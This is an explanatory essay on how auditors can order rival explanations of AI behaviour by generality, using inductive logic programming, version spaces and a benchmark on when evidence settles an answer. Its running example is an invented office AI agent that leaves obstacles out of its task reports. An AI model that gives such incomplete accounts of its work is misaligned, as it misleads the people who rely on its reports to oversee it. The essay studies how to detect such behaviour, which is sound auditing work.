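# Ordering competing explanations of model behaviour from specific to general

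## What does it mean for one explanation to be more general than another?

Auditors test an AI model to find out whether, and when, it behaves in ways that its developers or users would not accept. Much of this testing is done from the outside, by giving the model inputs and examining its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes such testing as fast, inexpensive and practical at scale. But any set of tests is finite, and a deployed model will receive inputs that no test included. Several explanations of a behaviour can therefore fit every test result and still give different predictions for untested cases. Some of these explanations cover strictly more cases than others.

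Relational learning is a branch of machine learning that looks for rules about how things are connected, such as which person sent a message to which other person. Its best-known form is inductive logic programming (ILP). *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) traces the field to a 1991 paper by Stephen Muggleton. An ILP system takes examples, counter-examples and background facts, and searches for logical rules that account for the examples but not the counter-examples. It orders the candidate rules from specific to general to keep the search organised. Researchers have used these systems on problems such as drug design. Whether they can help someone audit an AI model is an open question, and the answer depends on what exactly "more general" means.

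### A fictional agent that leaves things out

In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent for office work. In every task the agent hits an obstacle, such as a missing file or a refused login, and afterwards it writes a report. Only some reports mention the obstacle. An auditor suspects that three conditions may affect whether a report does so: whether the task had a deadline, whether it was long, and whether the person who reads the report also assigned the task. She has records of three runs.

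| Run | Deadline | Length | Assigned by | Report read by | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | yes | short | Ana | Ana | omitted |
| e2 | yes | long | Ben | Ben | omitted |
| e3 | no | long | Ana | Ben | mentioned |

An *explanation*, or hypothesis, is a statement of the conditions under which a model shows a behaviour or, if it is mechanistic, of the internal process that produces the behaviour. The auditor starts with conditions and writes down three candidates:

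- the deadline explanation: the agent omits the obstacle when the task has a deadline;
- the same-person explanation: the agent omits the obstacle when the reader and the assigner are the same person;
- the combined explanation: the agent omits the obstacle only when both of these hold.

A hypothesis *covers* a case if it predicts the behaviour in that case. It is *consistent* with the evidence if it covers every observed case with the behaviour and none without it. All three candidates are consistent because they cover e1 and e2 but not e3. "The agent omits obstacles on long tasks" is inconsistent because it covers e3 and doesn't cover e1.

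Definitions of "consistent" vary. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's machine-learning textbook, calls a hypothesis consistent if it classifies all the observed examples correctly, which is the sense used here. Cropper and Dumančić split this into two conditions, calling a hypothesis "complete" if it covers all the positive examples and "consistent" if it covers no negative ones.

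The three candidates make different predictions about tasks the auditor has not yet seen. None of them depends on task length, so four combinations are enough to show what each predicts.

| Deadline | Reader is assigner | Deadline explanation | Same-person explanation | Combined explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | omitted | omitted | omitted |
| yes | no | omitted | mentioned | mentioned |
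| no | yes | mentioned | omitted | mentioned |
| no | no | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned |

### An order with gaps in it

One hypothesis is *more general* than another if it covers every case that the other covers, and possibly more. Mitchell's chapter puts this in symbols. Let X be the set of all possible cases, and let h(x) = 1 mean that hypothesis h covers case x. Then

h₁ is more general than or equal to h₂ if and only if, for every x in X, h₂(x) = 1 implies h₁(x) = 1.

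If this holds in one direction and fails in the other, h₁ is strictly more general and h₂ is more specific. In the table, the combined explanation predicts an omission only in the top row. The deadline and same-person explanations each predict an omission in that row and in one other. The combined explanation is therefore more specific than either of them.

The deadline explanation and the same-person explanation cannot be ranked against each other because each covers tasks the other does not. Only the deadline explanation covers a rushed task whose report goes to a stranger, and only the same-person explanation covers an unhurried task whose report goes back to the person who assigned it. An order that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order. The textbook example in Mitchell's chapter is about the days on which a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport. "Sunny days with strong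 wind" and "sunny days with cool water" overlap, but neither set contains the other, and both lie inside "sunny days".

One explanation is more general than another only if it covers every case the other covers, so counting cases can't settle which is more general. Suppose ninety of the company's next hundred tasks have deadlines and only ten have reports that go back to the assigner. The deadline explanation covers far more tasks, but it isn't more general if even one of those ten has no deadline.

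Mitchell points out in his chapter that the order depends only on which cases satisfy each hypothesis, not on the test results for those cases. An auditor could therefore order her candidate explanations before running any tests.

### The same explanations as logical rules

ILP systems need the candidates in a stricter notation. A *predicate* is a named property or relation, such as `deadline(E)` for "task E has a deadline" or `reader(E,A)` for "person A reads the report on task E". A *clause* is an if-then rule with its conclusion, called the head, on the left and its conditions, called the body, on the right. The sign between them means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and".

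```
omits(E) :- deadline(E).
omits(E) :- assigner(E,A), reader(E,A).
omits(E) :- deadline(E), assigner(E,A), reader(E,A).
```

Capital letters are variables, so E stands for any task and A for any person. A occurs twice in the same-person rule, so the person who assigned the task must also be the reader. Because A is a variable, the rule applies to Ana, to Ben and to people who join the company next year. A relational learner can build the same-person condition from two simpler relations, while a learner that works from an ordinary table could use it only if someone had added a column for it.

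The records become *background knowledge*, the facts and rules about the cases that the learner is given, such as `deadline(e1)`, `assigner(e1,ana)` and `reader(e1,ana)`. *Learning Onto-Relational Rules with Inductive Logic Programming* (2012) describes the usual setting, in which a hypothesis covers an observation if it logically entails that observation. The deadline rule and the fact `deadline(e1)` together entail `omits(e1)`, so the rule covers e1. Most ILP systems compare two clauses by their form rather than by lists of cases, using a test called θ-subsumption. For example, the form of the clauses above shows that the combined rule is the deadline rule with two conditions added.

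### Why the more general explanation makes the bolder claim

Whether the more general hypothesis implies the other or is implied by it depends on whether the hypotheses are whole rules or conditions. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* compares conditions, and calls a hypothesis more general if the other hypothesis implies it. For example, a task that has a deadline and returns to its assigner has a deadline, so the narrow condition implies the broad one. *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses*, a paper on the theory of inductive logic programming, compares whole rules, and gives one ordering in which a clause is more general if it implies the other. For example, if every task with a deadline leads to an omission, then so does every task that has a deadline and returns to its assigner, so the broad rule implies the narrow one but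 not the reverse.

Stated as an if-then rule, the more general explanation asserts more and can be wrong in more ways. A single rushed task with an honest report refutes the deadline rule, whoever reads the report. The same run refutes the combined rule only if the reader had also assigned the task. Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) likewise uses the relation between a class and its subclasses to compare how falsifiable theories are. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies a related idea to neural networks. It lists precision as one of the virtues of an explanation, meaning the degree to which its predictions concentrate on some possible observations and rule out others.

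The word "only" in the combined explanation complicates this. ILP usually uses the closed-world assumption, under which anything the rules and facts do not entail counts as false. This in effect adds an "only" to every hypothesis. The combined explanation then also risks being wrong, because it predicts an honest report on a rushed task that goes to a stranger, where the deadline explanation predicts an omission. One such run would refute one of the two explanations. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure they would be equally precise, since each makes a definite prediction for every run. The deadline explanation is still bolder in a narrower sense, because it predicts the unwanted behaviour in more cases.

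People tend to read a stated condition as a necessary one, even when nobody has said "only". *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail* (Clarke, 2015) gives the example of Eve, who hallucinates after taking more than 1,000 mg of mescaline. If we say she hallucinated because she took that dose and is a lawyer, both facts are true but the explanation is wrong, because it suggests that her profession made a difference. Likewise, an auditor who writes that a model does something "under a deadline, when the assigner reads the report" suggests that it matters who reads the report, even if she never tested the two conditions separately.

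For safety, what matters is how widely the behaviour occurs. Suppose the company accepts the combined explanation and has someone other than the assigner read each report. The omissions stop if either the combined explanation or the same-person explanation is true. If the deadline explanation is true, they continue in every rushed task, and the company now believes it has solved the problem. When a broader explanation containing a narrower one is true, the model makes every omission it would have made under the narrower one, plus others. If no omission does any good, overlooking the broader explanation is therefore at least as bad as overlooking the narrower one.

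The three runs fit all three candidates equally well, so none of this makes the broader explanation more likely. According to Mitchell's chapter, it is unclear whether a learner should prefer the most specific consistent hypothesis, the most general, or something in between. Believing too broad an explanation also has a downside, because the company would distrust sound reports and pay people to check them. An auditor can put off choosing and keep all the consistent hypotheses, a set Mitchell calls the version space.

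### Wider scope and coarser description

People also call an explanation "general" when it leaves out detail, which is different from covering more cases. Philosophers often praise explanations for abstracting away from detail, and Clarke finds four distinct meanings in that phrase, which he argues are independent of one another. One is the breadth of the class that a generalisation covers. For example, a rule about mescaline in mammals applies to monkeys as well as people. Another is how much detail an explanation gives about the factors it cites, as with Eve's profession.

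Clarke also complains that the term "scope" blurs two kinds of breadth. A generalisation can cover more individuals, or more states of the same individuals, such as every possible dose instead of a few narrow bands. For an auditor, both kinds add cases, so *scope* can simply mean the set of cases a hypothesis covers, as distinct from how coarsely it describes the mechanism.

The difference becomes clear once an explanation refers to what happens inside the network. A network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. A *feature* is a direction or unit in those activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as "there is a deadline". Barez and colleagues require a feature's activity both to predict the concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. In practice, the word is used more loosely, and *Causality is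 Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it may refer to single neurons, directions or parts of circuits. A *circuit* is a part of the network's computation that researchers take to produce a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe it as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose connections show how information flows between them.

Two mechanistic explanations of the invented agent can differ in detail but have the same scope. The coarse one is that an internal signal for time pressure suppresses any mention of the obstacle. The fine one specifies a feature in the twentieth layer, the component that reads it, and the words whose probability that component lowers. If both apply to all tasks with a deadline and to no others, neither is more general in the sense defined above. Restricting the coarse explanation to cases where the reader is also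 the assigner would narrow its scope without making its account of the mechanism more detailed.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a satisfactory mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm that approximates the model's behaviour, and a "where", the way the network's parts carry out that algorithm. A coarse explanation gives the "what" and leaves most of the "where" open. Causal abstraction is a separate formal theory for matching high-level descriptions to low-level computation.

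A coarser explanation can apply to more models, which helps to explain why people conflate coarseness with breadth. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that a circuit's algorithm stays fairly constant across training and model size even when the components that implement it change. A description of the algorithm may therefore hold for many networks, while a list of components holds for one. This breadth across models gives no reason to think that the agent at hand will omit obstacles in more of its tasks.

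Explanations with the same scope can also disagree. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. Even for a single model, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe how two teams, Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, studied the same network on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that each appeared valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. If both explanations predict the same outputs on that task, they cover the same cases, so an ordering by scope ranks them equally.

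## How does relational learning put hypotheses in order?

An ILP system may have to compare thousands of rules and cannot list every possible task for each one, so most systems rely on a test called θ-subsumption. A rule that passes this test against another is certain to be at least as general, but one that fails may still be more general in ways that the rules' wording does not show.

### Comparing two rules by their wording

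The test treats a clause as a set of literals. A literal is a single statement such as `reader(E,A)`, marked as belonging to the head or the body. A substitution, written θ, replaces variables with other variables or with names, and makes the same replacement everywhere in the clause. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, give the definition, which they credit to Gordon Plotkin:

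clause C θ-subsumes clause D if and only if some substitution θ makes Cθ ⊆ D.

Cθ is the clause you get by applying θ to C, and ⊆ means "is a subset of". Here is a small example using the invented office agent.

```
C:  omits(E) :- assigner(E,A), reader(E,B).
D:  omits(E) :- assigner(E,A), reader(E,A).
```

C predicts an omission whenever somebody assigned the task and somebody reads the report. These may be the same person, since different variables can stand for one person. D, the same-person explanation, predicts an omission whenever one person does both. Replacing B with A turns C into D, so C subsumes D. D does not subsume C, because a substitution would have to leave A unchanged in the first condition and change it to B in the second, and no substitution can do both. C is therefore strictly more general than D. In run e3, Ana assigned the task, Ben read the report and the agent mentioned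 the obstacle, which counts against C but not against D.

Some comparisons need no replacement. The deadline rule's literals are already a subset of the combined rule's, so the deadline rule subsumes the combined rule.

An ordinary table of yes/no attributes has no equivalent of the step from D to C. Suppose the columns are "Ana assigned it", "Ben assigned it", "Ana reads it" and "Ben reads it". A learner generalises a rule by deleting conditions. It can reduce "Ana assigned it and Ana reads it" to "Ana assigned it" or to "Ana reads it", but never to "the same person did both". The auditor can add a "same person" column by hand only if she already suspects that it matters. With five roles per task instead of two, she would need ten such columns, one for each pair of roles.

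*A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists this fixed vocabulary of attributes as a limitation of the rule learners that came before ILP. ILP still depends on vocabulary to some extent, since somebody has to supply `assigner` and `reader`.

### The shape of the order

If every rule must have `omits(E)` as its head, the rule with no conditions is the single top of the order, and it predicts an omission in every task. The order branches below it. This sketch shows a small part of the order. A line down from one rule to another means that the first subsumes the second, and "assigned and read" is rule C.

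```
                     always omits
                    /            \
            deadline              assigned and read
                    \            /                 \
          deadline, assigned and read          same person
                                 \             /
                                    combined
```

The deadline rule and the same-person rule share no conditions, so neither subsumes the other. This matches the earlier comparison by cases.

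Some clauses with different wording subsume each other. "The agent omits the obstacle if someone reads the report" is equivalent to the longer rule `omits(E) :- reader(E,A), reader(E,B)`. Both cover the same tasks, because one person can satisfy both conditions of the longer rule. To handle such duplicates, Plotkin defined the reduced clause, which is the shortest clause in each group of equivalents. It is unique apart from the names of its variables, and Muggleton and De Raedt advise that ILP systems work only with reduced clauses.

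Reduced clauses form a lattice, which means that any two have a unique least general rule above both and a unique most general rule below both. For the deadline and same-person rules, the closest rule above is "always omits" and the closest below is the combined rule.

The lattice also contains infinite chains, which make upward steps harder than downward ones. One can write a rule in which the reader forwards the report to someone, a narrower rule in which that person forwards it again, and so on without end. Every rule in this chain is more general than the rule in which the reader forwards reports to himself, but none is the closest to that rule. Muggleton and De Raedt give an abstract version of this chain and conclude that, unless the language is restricted, the most specific generalisation of such a clause would need infinitely many literals.

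### Generalising from two cases

Starting from a pair of clauses avoids this problem. The *least general generalisation* of two clauses is the most specific clause that is at least as general as both. Plotkin's 1971 doctoral thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, shows that any two clauses have one when there is no background knowledge, and that a program can compute it. The work grew out of a suggestion by a colleague, R. J. Popplestone, that the converse of unification might be useful for induction. Unification, which logic programs rely on, finds the most general common instance of two expressions.

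To apply the method to the first two runs, the auditor writes each run as a clause, with the recorded facts as its conditions.

```
omits(e1) :- deadline(e1), short(e1), assigner(e1,ana), reader(e1,ana).
omits(e2) :- deadline(e2), long(e2), assigner(e2,ben), reader(e2,ben).
```

She then pairs each literal of the first clause with each literal of the second that has the same predicate and is on the same side of the rule. She drops any literal without a partner. Within each pair, she keeps whatever is identical and replaces whatever differs with a variable. She must always use the same variable for the same two names, so e1 and e2 become E throughout, and Ana and Ben become A.

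| From e1 | From e2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `omits(e1)` | `omits(e2)` | `omits(E)` |
| `deadline(e1)` | `deadline(e2)` | `deadline(E)` |
| `short(e1)` | no partner | dropped |
| no partner | `long(e2)` | dropped |
| `assigner(e1,ana)` | `assigner(e2,ben)` | `assigner(E,A)` |
| `reader(e1,ana)` | `reader(e2,ben)` | `reader(E,A)` |

The result is the combined explanation. The method found the same-person condition without being given it, because the pair of Ana and Ben appeared in both roles and was replaced by the same variable each time.

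Pairing every literal with every possible partner can leave redundant conditions. Muggleton and De Raedt give an example of two fathers: Tom, who has a daughter, and Jef, who has a son. The resulting rule requires that X is a parent of Y, X is male, and some Z is male. The third condition comes from pairing Tom with Jef's son. It is redundant because X already satisfies it, so reducing the clause removes it.

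Further runs push the generalisation upwards. Suppose that in a fourth run the task has a deadline, Ana assigns it, Ben reads the report, and the agent again omits the obstacle. The combined rule now has to generalise with a case in which A meets Ana in one role and Ben in the other. These are two different pairs, so they produce two different variables:

```
omits(E) :- deadline(E), assigner(E,A), reader(E,B).
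```

Every task at this company has an assigner and a reader, so this rule amounts to the deadline explanation.

The least general generalisation also shows whether a single rule can be enough. Idestam-Almquist points out in *Generalization of Clauses under Implication* that any clause that generalises all the cases also generalises the least general generalisation. If the least general generalisation covers a counter-example, so does every other clause that covers all the cases. Suppose instead that the agent's third omission came in a short task with no deadline, and that Ana assigned the task and Ben read the report. The least general generalisation of all three omissions would then be rule C, which covers the honest report in e3, so no single rule in this vocabulary could fit the evidence. The auditor would have to conclude that the behaviour has more than one trigger, that her vocabulary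 lacks a condition that matters, or that a record is wrong.

### Moving down in small steps

Many ILP systems work in the other direction, starting from a very general rule and narrowing it. A *refinement operator* takes a clause and returns slightly more specific ones. Ehud Shapiro introduced the idea, and Muggleton and De Raedt reduce it to two basic operations: applying a substitution and adding literals. Starting from the top, one path to the same-person explanation is:

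```
omits(E).
omits(E) :- assigner(E,A).
omits(E) :- assigner(E,A), reader(E,B).
omits(E) :- assigner(E,A), reader(E,A).
```

The first two steps each add a literal, and the last replaces B with A.

The order lets a system discard many rules at once. "The agent omits obstacles on long tasks" does not cover e1, so adding conditions to it can't produce a rule that does. Rule C covers the honest report in e3, so every rule more general than C also covers it. Candidate elimination, a method for tracking all the remaining hypotheses, uses the same two facts.

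*The lattice structure and refinement operators for the hypothesis space* (Tamaddoni-Nezhad and Muggleton, 2009) cites a proof that a refinement operator cannot both reach every more specific clause and avoid reaching the same clause by several routes. A designer therefore has to accept either repeated work or a weaker guarantee of what the search will reach.

#### The most specific rule for one example

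A search that starts from the top has no natural floor, since one can always add another condition. Muggleton (1995), in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, supplies one by building a *bottom clause*, the most specific rule that explains a single example given the background knowledge. Let B be the background knowledge, H the hypothesis and e the example. Writing ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⊨ for "entails", the requirement that the hypothesis explain the example can be turned around:

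B ∧ H ⊨ e is equivalent to B ∧ ¬e ⊨ ¬H.

Muggleton's system, Progol, collects the facts that follow from B and ¬e. For e1 these include the recorded facts about the task and the denial of `omits(e1)`. Negating the whole collection turns it back into a rule, and replacing names with variables gives the bottom clause:

```
omits(E) :- deadline(E), short(E), assigner(E,A), reader(E,A).
```

Progol then searches between the empty clause at the top and this clause at the bottom, considering only rules that subsume the bottom clause. A bottom clause can in principle be infinitely long, so Progol's users prevent this by declaring which predicates may appear and how their arguments may connect. Muggleton found that with fewer than ten such declarations, the bottom clause usually had fewer than 100 literals.

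Of the rules that fit the examples, Progol returns only the one with the highest score. When the head has no output to compute, as here, the score is the number of examples the rule explains, minus the number of its conditions, minus the number of counter-examples it covers. All three candidates explain two omissions and cover no honest report. The deadline explanation has one condition and scores 1, the same-person explanation has two and scores 0, and the combined explanation has three and scores −1. Progol would therefore return the deadline explanation, while a method that stopped at the least general generalisation would return the combined one from the same evidence. The ranking also depends on which predicates the auditor defines. If a single predicate expressed "reader and assigner are the same person", the same-person explanation would have one condition and would tie with the deadline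 explanation.

#### Rules the search never reaches

A bottom clause can also prevent the search from reaching some rules. In e1, Ana both assigned the task and read the report, so the bottom clause uses one variable, A, for both roles. To reach a rule with separate variables, a system has to split A into two. Tamaddoni-Nezhad and Muggleton report that Progol does this by default, while Aleph, another widely used ILP system, only selects literals from the bottom clause and leaves their variables unchanged.

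A half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and outputs a sum and a carry, illustrates the problem. The correct rule needs four variables, one for each input and output. But the only possible values are 0 and 1, so the bottom clause for any example has at most two variables, and Aleph cannot find the rule with its default settings. Aleph can find it with variable splitting turned on, but it then works from a bottom clause of 101 literals, compared with 9 in Progol.

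For the office agent, suppose the true condition is that a manager assigned the task and someone in finance reads the report. Ana is a manager in finance. If Aleph starts from e1 with its default settings, every rule it considers that includes both conditions will also require the manager and the finance employee to be the same person. Starting from a run with two different people would avoid this. Progol also misses some rules that subsume the bottom clause, because its implementation goes through the clause from left to right and uses each literal only once. So when a system doesn't return an explanation, the auditor can't infer that the evidence has ruled it out.

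### Rules that apply to their own results

A clause implies every clause it θ-subsumes. But a recursive clause, whose conclusion can serve as one of its own conditions, can also imply a clause it does not θ-subsume. The standard example, which Muggleton takes from Plotkin's thesis, uses the natural numbers, where `s(X)` means the number after X.

```
nat(s(X)) :- nat(X).
nat(s(s(Y))) :- nat(Y).
```

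The first clause means that the number after any natural number is natural. Applying it twice gives the second clause, so the first clause implies the second but does not subsume it. For the heads to match, X must become `s(Y)`, so the condition `nat(X)` becomes `nat(s(Y))`, which does not occur in the second clause.

An agent that copies the style of its own last report could produce the same pattern. Let `follows(E,F)` mean that task E comes directly after task F.

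```
omits(E) :- follows(E,F), omits(F).
omits(E) :- follows(E,F), follows(F,G), omits(G).
```

An omission in one task leads to an omission in the next under the first rule, and to an omission two tasks later under the second. The first rule implies the second, but no substitution turns the first into a subset of the second.

The gap also affects generalisation from cases. Idestam-Almquist takes two clauses as input, "if 0 is a number, then so is 1" and "if 1 is a number, then so is 3". Plotkin's method generalises them to "if y is a number, then so is the number after x", where x and y are unrelated. This is too broad to be a useful definition. The least general generalisation under implication is "if x is a number, then so is the number after x", which keeps the connection.

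ILP systems accept this because implication is harder to work with. Idestam-Almquist cites a proof by Schmidt-Schauss that no procedure can decide, for every pair of clauses, whether one implies the other. There is a procedure for deciding θ-subsumption, though it can be slow. Idestam-Almquist proposes a compromise called T-implication, which checks implication using only a chosen finite set of terms. T-implication is decidable and handles some recursive cases that θ-subsumption does not.

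An auditor can often ignore the gap between θ-subsumption and implication. Muggleton shows that, apart from clauses that are true by logic alone, the two differ only when the more general clause can combine with itself. None of the three candidate explanations can, since `omits` appears only in their heads. The gap matters when an explanation refers to the agent's earlier behaviour, as in the copying example.

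### How background knowledge changes the order

Wording alone can also miss a connection that follows from facts about the world. Suppose some of the agent's tasks are financial audits, and the auditor compares these two explanations:

```
omits(E) :- audit(E).
omits(E) :- deadline(E).
```

Neither clause subsumes the other, because they have no condition in common. Suppose the company gives every audit a deadline, and the auditor adds this to the background knowledge as `deadline(E) :- audit(E)`. This clause and the deadline rule together entail the audit rule. If every task with a deadline leads to an omission and every audit has a deadline, then every audit leads to an omission. The deadline explanation is therefore more general relative to this background knowledge.

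Plotkin extended θ-subsumption to handle such cases. In *relative subsumption*, as Muggleton and De Raedt describe it, one derives a new clause from the general rule and the background knowledge, using each clause at most once, and then applies the ordinary θ-subsumption test to the new clause. In this example, chaining the deadline rule with the fact about audits gives the audit rule word for word.

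Expanding the narrower rule instead gives the same answer. Since every audit has a deadline, the audit rule covers the same cases if its condition becomes `audit(E), deadline(E)`, and the deadline rule subsumes this longer version. Progol does this expansion automatically when it builds a bottom clause. In one of Muggleton's examples, the background knowledge is that dogs are pets and pets are animals, and the fact to explain is that dogs are nice. The resulting bottom clause has three conditions, that X is a dog, a pet and an animal, so the search can include "pets are nice" and "animals are nice" as broader explanations.

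Background knowledge can also make two rules equivalent. Rule C is more specific than "always omits" when we compare only their wording, but the two rules cover the same tasks because every task at the company has an assigner and a reader.

The order is then only as reliable as the background knowledge. If a few audits have no deadline, the audit explanation covers tasks that the deadline explanation does not, and neither is more general. Adding the rule that all audits have deadlines excludes every possible case in which an audit has none, so the auditor needs a reason to expect future audits to have deadlines too, such as a company policy. Her records aren't enough, even if every audit in them had a deadline.

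Generalising from cases also becomes harder. Plotkin showed that, with unrestricted background knowledge, the least general generalisation of two clauses may be infinite. Golem, an earlier ILP system, avoided this by using a finite list of ground facts (facts without variables) instead of general rules. Even then, according to Muggleton, n such facts and m examples can produce a clause with up to (n + 1)ᵐ literals, so Golem also restricted the kinds of rule it considered.

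### Hypotheses with several rules

When a behaviour has several triggers, a hypothesis can be a set of clauses. Muggleton and De Raedt order whole hypotheses by entailment, so G is more general than S if and only if G ⊨ S. Adding a clause to a hypothesis makes it more general, and adding a condition to one of its clauses makes it more specific, unless the change leaves the hypothesis equivalent.

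Allowing sets gives the auditor a candidate that was not on her original list, in which either trigger is enough:

```
omits(E) :- deadline(E).
omits(E) :- assigner(E,A), reader(E,A).
```

This hypothesis covers e1 and e2 but not e3, so it is consistent with the evidence. It is also strictly more general than each of her first three explanations, because it predicts an honest report only when the task has no deadline and the reader is someone other than the assigner.

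One set of clauses is at least as general as another if, for each clause in the second, some clause in the first subsumes it. Checking for this can miss cases in which several clauses together entail a clause that none of them subsumes. Suppose one hypothesis consists of the rules "a deadline puts the agent under time pressure" and "under time pressure, the agent omits obstacles". Together they entail the rule "under a deadline, the agent omits obstacles", but neither subsumes it. This limitation matters for explanations that mention internal states, because they often connect a condition to a behaviour through an intermediate step.

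Allowing a hypothesis to be a set of rules also weakens one of the shortcuts for discarding rules. A rule that does not cover e1 cannot explain the behaviour alone, but it can belong to a hypothesis in which another rule covers e1. For example, "The agent omits obstacles on short tasks" does not cover e2, but that rule and the deadline rule together fit the three runs.

At the specific end, a hypothesis can simply list the observed omissions, `omits(e1)` and `omits(e2)`. This list is consistent with the evidence and predicts no omission in any other task. It will always be among the explanations that fit unless the auditor limits the number and form of the rules, or requires them to be shorter than the list of cases they explain.

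## How can one keep track of the explanations that still fit the evidence?

After three runs, the office agent's auditor has three explanations that fit, few enough to list. With a richer vocabulary, she could have millions. Tom Mitchell worked out how to keep track of such a set by ordering the explanations from specific to general and storing only the most specific and most general ones that fit.

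A *version space* is the set of all hypotheses in a chosen language that are consistent with the evidence so far. Its *specific boundary* consists of its most specific members, and its *general boundary* of its most general ones. The two boundaries determine the whole version space, because a hypothesis belongs to it exactly when it is at least as general as some member of the specific boundary and at least as specific as some member of the general boundary. The language has to exclude the endless chains of forwarding rules described earlier, because they can leave a boundary without members.

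Mitchell's procedure for updating the boundaries is called *candidate elimination*. For the office agent it starts with "never omits" as the specific boundary and "always omits" as the general boundary. Each run then changes them:

- After an omission, drop every member of the general boundary that does not cover the run, and widen every member of the specific boundary that does not cover it, by as little as possible.
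- After an honest report, drop every member of the specific boundary that covers the run, and narrow every member of the general boundary that covers it, by as little as possible.

The method keeps a new hypothesis only if it lies between the two boundaries. It also removes any member of the general boundary that is more specific than another member of that boundary, and any member of the specific boundary that is more general than another member of that one.

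### Running it on the office agent

Suppose a rule can depend on whether there is a deadline, whether the task is short or long, and whether the assigner and reader are the same person. For each of these, the rule can require one option, require the other, or leave it open. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules, plus "never omits".

| Evidence | Specific boundary | General boundary | Explanations left |
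|---|---|---|---|
| none | never omits | always omits | 28 |
| e1: deadline, short, same person; omitted | deadline, short and same person | always omits | 8 |
| e2: deadline, long, same person; omitted | deadline and same person | always omits | 4 |
| e3: no deadline, long, different people; mentioned | deadline and same person | deadline; same person | 3 |

"Always omits" covers run e3, so the procedure has to narrow that rule by one condition. Requiring any one of a deadline, a short task or the same person would exclude e3. But "short tasks" does not cover e2, so it no longer lies above the specific boundary and the procedure discards it. The remaining candidates are exactly the auditor's three, so her list was complete in this language.

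Suppose she makes a fourth run, with a deadline and two different people. If the agent omits the obstacle, the same-person explanation does not cover the run, so she removes it from the general boundary. She also widens the specific boundary from "deadline and same person" to "deadline". The two boundaries now coincide, and only the deadline explanation is left.

If the agent mentions the obstacle instead, the deadline explanation is wrong. The general boundary shrinks to "same person", the specific boundary doesn't change, and two explanations remain. A fifth run, with no deadline and one person in both roles, would distinguish between them.

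### Do the surviving explanations agree?

The boundaries also show which untested cases the evidence has already settled. If every member of the specific boundary covers a case, all the surviving explanations predict an omission there. If no member of the general boundary covers it, they all predict an honest report. In any other case, their predictions differ. After the first three runs, their predictions match for rushed tasks with one person in both roles and for unhurried tasks with two people, but differ for the other two combinations.

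*SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell these situations apart. Each item describes a made-up language. Eight yes/no features of its vocabulary and grammar allow 256 possible languages, a logical condition printed in the prompt halves that to 128, and three dictionary entries leave 16. The model gets a question about the language and must either answer or abstain. In one example, "helu" means FOX in all 16 languages, so a model asked for its meaning should answer. But sentences start with the subject in eight of the languages and with the verb in the other eight, so a model asked about word order should abstain.

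A program produced a certificate for every item by checking all the possible languages. The certificate shows either that all the languages that still fit the evidence give the same answer or that two specific ones give different answers. Xu and Guan also prove that when the answers differ, no learner with only this evidence can guarantee a correct answer.

Two earlier designs of the benchmark were discarded. In the first, a shortcut that ignored the content of the evidence still chose correctly between answering and abstaining 93% of the time. In the second, every label could be worked out from the number of survivors. In the final version, each set of evidence comes with one question of each kind and always leaves 16 survivors, so a model that always answers, or always abstains, makes the right choice exactly half the time. The benchmark has 12,288 items built from 192 templates, and a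 conventional program that reads only the prompt gets every one right.

The main test covered eight open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, which had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Whether a model answered was almost unrelated to whether the evidence determined the answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question, while Qwen2.5-32B abstained on nearly all of them. The items form linked groups of eight, with one group per template in this test, and no model got a whole group right.

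A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, completed 11 of the 192 groups when it could reason in writing, and none when it couldn't. A version with 1.7 billion parameters wrote thousands of words of reasoning per question and completed none, so written reasoning alone was not enough. These models are fairly old or small, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest current models.

For an auditor, the conventional program's perfect score matters more. Once she has written down her explanations and evidence, she can compute whether the surviving explanations agree without using a language model. But Xu and Guan state that the certificate holds only relative to the declared set of hypotheses. If the true explanation is outside that set, all the survivors can agree and be wrong.

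### Choosing the next run

If the remaining explanations split evenly on a question, the existing evidence can't answer it, but the question makes an excellent next test. Mitchell's chapter recommends choosing a case that half of the remaining explanations cover, because either result then eliminates half of them. If such a case is always available, ⌈log₂ n⌉ tests are enough to reduce n explanations to one, so four tests are enough for 16 explanations.

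With three candidates an even split is impossible. A rushed task with two people separates the deadline explanation from the other two, and an unhurried task with one person in both roles separates the same-person explanation from the other two. If the auditor adds the explanation that either trigger is enough, she has four candidates, and these two runs settle the matter whatever happens:

| Rushed task, two people | Unhurried task, one person | Explanation left |
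|---|---|---|
| omitted | omitted | either trigger is enough |
| omitted | mentioned | deadline |
| mentioned | omitted | same person |
| mentioned | mentioned | both triggers together |

This way of choosing tests assumes that the right explanation is on the list. A run for which all the candidates predict the same result can't help choose between them, but only such a run can refute them all at once.

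### When no explanation is left

Suppose the auditor goes back to the first three runs and adds an unhurried task with two different people, in which the agent omits the obstacle. Neither member of the general boundary covers this run, so both drop out. The specific boundary would have to widen to "always omits", but that also covers the honest report in e3, so the version space is empty.

The possible causes are the same as when a least general generalisation covers a counter-example. The data may be noisy, either because a record is wrong or because the agent behaves partly at random. A predicate may be missing, such as whether the reader had asked for a short report. Or the agent may have a second, independent reason to omit obstacles.

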